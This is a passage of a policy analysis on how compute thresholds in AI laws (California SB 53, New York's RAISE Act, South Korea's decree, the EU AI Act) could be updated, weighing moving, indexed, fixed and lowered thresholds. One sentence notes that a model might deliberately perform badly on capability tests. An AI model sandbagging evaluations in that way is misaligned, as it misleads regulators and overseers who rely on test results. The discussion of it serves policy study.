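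Governor Gavin Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. Revising the compute threshold every year wouldn't have addressed his objection while the cost test remained.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, with no cost test, and counts later training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, towards the total. The most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

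SB 53 replaces the updates that SB 1047 required with recommendations. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions, including the compute and revenue thresholds, but the legislature doesn't have to follow its advice. The department must consider how simple the test for coverage is, whether developers can tell in advance if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. These criteria give the department some reason to prefer a number that developers can check before training starts.

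The yearly report gives California a set date when an official body has to state publicly whether the threshold still works. The EU has no such date. The report doesn't ensure that anything changes, and the Federal Reserve's long delay in updating its bank coefficients shows that even a body with the power to act may not use it.

### New York and South Korea

New York amended its RAISE Act before the main duties took effect but kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also had a $100 million cost test. It covered distilled models, meaning those trained on the outputs of a larger covered model, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

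Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments replaced the test based on computing costs with a revenue threshold of $500 million. Like many changes to bank thresholds, this one came from a political negotiation over which companies should face the rules, and it had little to do with new evidence about how much compute makes a model dangerous. The 10^26 figure remains in the statute, so changing it would ordinarily take another act of the legislature.

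South Korea made its compute threshold easier to change by setting it in a presidential decree rather than in the statute. The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of the largest AI systems to assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds criteria about the state of the technology and the level of risk.

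The government can amend the decree without a vote in the National Assembly. It must normally give the public at least 40 days to comment, and the cabinet must then consider the change. Unlike in the EU, parliament has no set period in which it can block a new threshold. The government could therefore act faster than the Commission, but neither has a formula for deciding when to act.

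## Proposals for an AI threshold that moves, and how they fare against the evidence

Most people who study compute thresholds expect them to change, but they disagree about the direction. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom requested, received more than 60 comments as a draft. Many commenters wanted thresholds that adapt over time. All who discussed compute thresholds saw significant flaws in them, though some still thought them necessary.

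The main proposals are to tie the threshold to the most advanced models, adjust it using an index, revise it through individual decisions, keep it fixed, or lower it and perhaps measure something other than compute. Each has a serious weakness, mainly because a threshold that limits the number of models it covers can't also keep covering the same abilities.

### Following the frontier

Heim and Koessler described the frontier-linked threshold in 2024 as an alternative to a fixed number that regulators revise. They didn't choose between the two, but they thought regulators should be able to adjust even an automatic threshold as they learn which models are risky.

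*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) also treats frontier AI as a category that changes over time, but it doesn't propose a threshold that rises with the largest training run. It does quote another paper's definition, which compares a new model with the average of the most capable existing models.

Later work supports a moving threshold more clearly. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models may have to rise as compute grows. Erben and colleagues' 2025 study for the Commission recommends covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which also implies a rising threshold.

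Lawmakers would have to choose how far below the largest run to set the threshold, which is a judgment about risk. According to Heim and Koessler, a threshold above the current frontier covers only the few models whose abilities are hardest to predict, while one well below it leaves a margin for error but burdens many developers whose models turn out to be harmless. They think the lower threshold could be justified if society adapts too slowly to new abilities.

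If the threshold is a fraction of the largest training run, a single huge run can exempt every rival from the rules. Basing it on the largest runs of several leading developers would fix most of this. Public estimates put the largest known runs of xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI at 5 × 10^26, 1.5 × 10^26 and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest figure would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and so would one set at a third of the middle figure. If xAI then finished a run ten times as large, the first threshold would rise to 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the second would stay the same.

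A time lag also helps. The law could base each year's threshold on runs finished the year before, so developers would know it in advance, but the threshold would always be somewhat out of date. If the frontier grows 4.5-fold a year, a tenth of last year's largest run is only a 45th of this year's. In the earlier toy example, the lag would raise the number of new models covered each year from 15 to about 25.

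A third fix is to add a fixed threshold below the moving one. Models that fell below the moving threshold would then keep some lighter duties, such as notifying the regulator. *Frontier AI Regulation* also suggests a lower tier, but because someone could download an open model just below the threshold and train it further until its total compute exceeded the threshold. The paper considers minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute than the threshold.

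Secrecy is harder to deal with, because developers can't check a threshold that depends on their rivals' unpublished figures. Letting companies judge for themselves whether a law covers them isn't a good solution. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that few companies complied with an earlier New York AI rule that let them do this.

Regulators could collect the figures confidentially, but publishing a threshold of exactly a tenth of the largest run would reveal the size of that run. A threshold based on a rounded average of several developers' figures would reveal much less.

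### An index, and what it could measure

The Federal Reserve's plan to index bank scores to GDP works partly because government statisticians measure GDP across the whole economy, and eight banks can do little to change it. AI has no equivalent statistic. The closest candidates are the compute used in the largest training runs, the cost of those runs, and the price of hardware.

The choice of trend greatly affects the threshold. The table shows where the EU threshold would end up if it started at 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when negotiators agreed on it, and followed each trend for three years. The first three trends are the ones CNAS used in 2024.

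| Index | Growth per year | Threshold in December 2026 (FLOP) | Models with public estimates above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, doubling every 2.1 years | 1.4-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 | at most 14 |
| Cost of the largest runs, doubling every 10 months | 2.3-fold | 1.2 × 10^26 | 3 |
| Compute of the largest runs, doubling every 7 months | 3.3-fold | 3.5 × 10^26 | 2 |
| The same, at the toy example's rate | 4.5-fold | 9.1 × 10^26 | 0 |
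| The same, at Epoch AI's recent rate | 5-fold | 1.3 × 10^27 | 0 |

The threshold in the fourth row is 10^25 × 4.5³, or about 9 × 10^26. That is nearly twice the estimate for Grok 4, which had the largest training run known in September 2026, so the threshold might cover no model whose compute is publicly known. Any growth rate above about 3.7-fold a year would have had the same result, and several respectable estimates of the trend are higher.

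The index might still be reasonable if companies have kept larger runs secret. If the frontier has grown fivefold each year since Grok 4, the largest run is now well above 10^27, and the threshold of 9 × 10^26 would cover it. Outsiders can't tell whether such runs exist, so they couldn't tell whether the law still applied to anyone.

A formula based on past growth also sets the threshold too high when growth slows. In one CNAS scenario, spending rises more slowly and chips gradually stop improving. The largest training run still grows, from 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 to 2.6 × 10^27 in 2027 and 1.9 × 10^28 in 2030. A threshold that began at a tenth of the largest run in 2024 and rose 4.5-fold a year would be more than half the size of the largest run by 2027 and about eight times its size by 2030.

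Supporters of indexing could reply that the law should tie the threshold to measured growth, averaged over several years as in the Federal Reserve's plan. That would prevent most of the overshoot. But regulators would need the same confidential figures as for a frontier-linked threshold, and the result would be much like that threshold with a time lag.

Hardware prices are easier to observe. An index based on them would keep the cost of reaching the threshold roughly constant, so small developers wouldn't be covered just because chips got cheaper. It would do little else, because the threshold would rise far more slowly than the frontier.

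### Changing the threshold by decision

A regulator can consider things that no formula includes, such as whether tests have shown a class of models to be harmless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says governments should be able to change both the threshold number and what it measures. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), a comment on the draft from the legal research institute LawAI, warns that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete. LawAI considers a provision for updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because a law without one will soon stop covering what lawmakers intended.

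Regulators have been slow to make such decisions. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to examine the American threshold at least every couple of months. The Commission had the power to revise its own threshold but doesn't seem to have done so in the more than two years since the AI Act came into force. The Federal Reserve also had the power to update its bank coefficients but took more than a decade to re-evaluate them.

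A deadline or a trigger could make regulators use their power to change the threshold. Suppose the AI Act required the Commission to decide on a new threshold once more than 20 models exceeded the old one, 20 being the upper end of the range that Erben and colleagues recommend. Epoch AI's list reached 21 such models at the end of 2024, so the Commission would have had to decide before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. A trigger set at ten times GPT-4's compute would have been reached a little later, with Grok-3 in early 2025.

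The usual objection to frequent changes is that they reduce legal certainty. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* says that companies can prepare better if they know early whether a rule will apply to them. This is mainly a reason not to lower the threshold suddenly, because raising it relieves some developers of duties and adds none. A company that had planned to comply would lose only what it had spent on preparations. A regulator who wanted to lower the threshold could announce the change a year ahead and apply it only to new training runs.

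Regulators can also use discretion to expand a law beyond its purpose. *Frontier AI Regulation* warns of this "regulatory creep" when an expert body decides which capabilities are dangerous. It suggests that legislatures list the factors the body must consider, such as the scale and probability of harm, but acknowledges that these would be difficult and contentious to estimate. The same approach could work for a compute threshold, as long as the list included reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold.

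### Leaving the threshold where it is

A growing number of covered models may simply mean there is more to oversee. If 77 models have the capabilities that worried lawmakers in GPT-4, raising the threshold would reduce the regulator's workload without reducing the danger.

CNAS argues more specifically that a fixed threshold that looks too low today could be useful later, against abilities that no model has yet. It projects that the largest training runs will reach 10^28 FLOP in the late 2020s, and that about five years later, better algorithms would let a developer match the resulting models with only 10^26. If the American threshold were still 10^26, it would cover the new model, but a threshold that had risen with the frontier would miss it.

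CNAS also expected a fixed threshold of 10^26 to affect few developers in the 2020s. It estimated that a run of this size would cost $155 million in 2024 and still $30 million in 2029. This part of the argument is weaker for the EU's threshold of 10^25, because a run of that size takes a tenth of the compute. At the same prices it would cost about $16 million in 2024 and $3 million in 2029, which many companies and some universities could afford.

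The main objection is that regulators have limited time. If they must supervise 165 models by the end of 2028, as Kumar and Manning forecast, they may examine the most dangerous ones less carefully.

How serious this is depends on which duties the threshold triggers. If it is only a first filter, as Heim and Koessler recommend, notifications for 165 models are manageable. Reviewing a full risk assessment of each model would be much harder, so a fixed threshold makes more sense for light duties than for the whole of Article 55.

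### Lowering the threshold or replacing compute

Some argue for lowering the threshold because developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability. CNAS projected that a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 2028 would match one of 10^26 FLOP in 2024, though its assumed doubling time of 8.4 months gives about 2 × 10^24. With cheaper hardware as well, the cost of matching the 2024 model would fall from $155 million to about $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028.

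*Frontier AI Regulation* suggests lowering the threshold by formula. It also considers exempting every model below 10^26 FLOP, so that small companies and academics don't have to worry about the rules. Lawmakers couldn't do both for long, because a threshold that started at 10^26 FLOP and fell would soon cover the developers the exemption was meant to protect.

Heim and Koessler give another reason for a lower threshold, which is that models can be improved after pretraining. They cite estimates that these improvements can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, and suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. They expect the gains to have limits and think they are unlikely to let a model match one several generations larger.

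That now looks too confident. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with an estimated 1/86 of the training compute, although better data and distillation may explain part of the difference. A tenfold margin would not have covered that gap.

Some critics doubt that regulators should rely on compute at all:

- *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major AI regulation assumes that larger pretraining runs are the main source of progress, and that recent events have undermined this assumption.
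- Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that a system's abilities also come from the software around the model and from the computing power used to run it.
- Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, want the EU's AI Office to reconsider compute thresholds because distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models weaken the link with risk. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported their project, though CERRE, which published the paper, says that they bear no responsibility for its contents.

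Finding a replacement is harder. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* compares thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's test results and its impact after release. It generally advises against using the developer's size, because important AI companies can have few employees, while a very large company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI.

Test results and impact are closer to what regulators care about, but nobody knows them before training. Heim and Koessler add that a company could choose convenient tests, and that a model might deliberately do badly on them. Impact is also hard to measure for open models, because the developer may not know how many people use them.

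They also considered effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms. They thought it could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if it were backed by an agreed set of tests. But in 2024 they advised regulators not to use it, because researchers disagreed about how to measure it. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index now supplies something like that set of tests. It would be a better basis for an AI index than training compute, but it scores models only after developers have built them.

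Most of these proposals therefore keep compute as a first filter for now and supplement it. LawAI prefers combining compute with other measures over using thresholds based on the developer. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (2026), a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton calls training compute a workable proxy for the frontier but wants definitions to change over time and focus on capabilities. Heim and Koessler took a similar position two years earlier.

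### The options under four tests

The table applies the same four tests to specific versions of these proposals. GPT-4, with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, represents the best model of 2023. A new model with the same ability would need much less compute, so the third column separates GPT-4 from a new equivalent. "Known" models are those with public evidence of their compute.

| Option | Models covered at the end of 2026 | Treatment of GPT-4 and a new equivalent | Predictability for developers | If the largest run stops growing |
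|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the largest run | About 15 new ones a year in one forecast; 5 known if Grok 4 is still the largest | Both exempt | Poor, unless the law uses last year's runs | The threshold stops too, and others catch up with it |
| 10^25 raised 4.5-fold a year since December 2023 | None known | Both exempt | Good | It soon covers nothing |
| 10^25 indexed to hardware prices | At most 14 known | Both exempt, GPT-4 only narrowly | Fairly good | It rises slowly until chips stop improving |
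| Raised to 10^26 by decision | 24 to 30 forecast; 3 known | Both exempt | Good if regulators give notice | It stays until the next decision |
| Fixed at 10^25 | About 77 forecast; 33 on the public list | GPT-4 covered, new equivalent exempt | Very good | The count keeps rising |
| 10^25 lowered threefold a year since GPT-4's release | Probably hundreds | Both covered | Good only if the law fixes the rate | It keeps falling |
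| 10^25 as a filter, then capability tests | About 77 notify; fewer have full duties | GPT-4 tested, new equivalent missed by the filter | Good for the filter, poor for the tests | More models notify, and tests decide the rest |

The third column shows how much a compute threshold misses. If efficiency has tripled every year since GPT-4's release, a developer could now match GPT-4 with about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Only the falling threshold, which would now be about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, would cover that model. A capability test doesn't help if an initial filter never selects the model for testing.

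That may not matter much for GPT-4, since few people now worry about models at its level. It will matter more in 2029 for models that match the best of 2026. If today's best models have dangerous abilities, every rising threshold would fail to cover cheaper models with the same abilities, and the fixed threshold might too.

An index with a preset growth rate does worst in the last column. When growth stops, it can end up covering no models while remaining formally in force, whereas the other options cover too many or too few. A frontier-linked threshold has a milder problem. It becomes fixed once the largest run stops growing, and more models then exceed it as hardware gets cheaper.

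### Where the comparison with banks holds and where it fails

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also uses banks as an example, but it cites the fixed US threshold of $250 billion in assets. The list of G-SIBs is a more interesting comparison for a threshold that moves, though how well it fits depends on the kind of harm.

A relative threshold fits best when many businesses depend on one model. If the model fails or its provider withdraws it, the damage depends on how easily customers can switch to another, just as the damage from a bank's failure depends on whether other banks can take over its work. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider a model's reach, and presumes a high impact on the market at a fixed number of 10,000 registered business users in the EU. But a model with 12,000 business users would be hard to replace if only 40,000 businesses used AI models, and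 much easier to replace if two million did.

A share-based score like the Basel Committee's would distinguish these two cases. But it would have to measure use, because training compute is a poor indicator of how many companies rely on a model.

The comparison with banks is much weaker for deliberate misuse. When a bank's rivals grow, its failure does less harm because they can take over more of its business. But if an older model can help someone make a biological weapon, a rival's larger training run doesn't reduce that ability.

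The best reply is that a model's danger depends on how much it adds to attackers' existing abilities. Suppose 1% of attempts at an attack succeed without AI, and 3% succeed with a model that anyone can download. A new model that also raises the rate to 3% adds almost nothing for an attacker who already has the first. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepts that better defences also reduce the danger, as do Heim and Koessler.

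This is a good argument for moving the threshold, but not for tying it to the largest training run. An attacker can't download a closed model, so a record training run by its developer doesn't change what is freely available. The new model may help defenders if the developer uses it to find and fix flaws, but nothing guarantees this. A threshold based on added risk would have to follow both the best open models and the state of defences. The withdrawn AI Diffusion rule followed the best open models for export controls, but no index of the state of defences exists.

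Added risk can also mislead regulators if they compare each model only with the ones just before it. If four open models in a row each raise the attack's success rate by one percentage point, each adds little to what was already available, but together they raise the rate from 1% to 5%.
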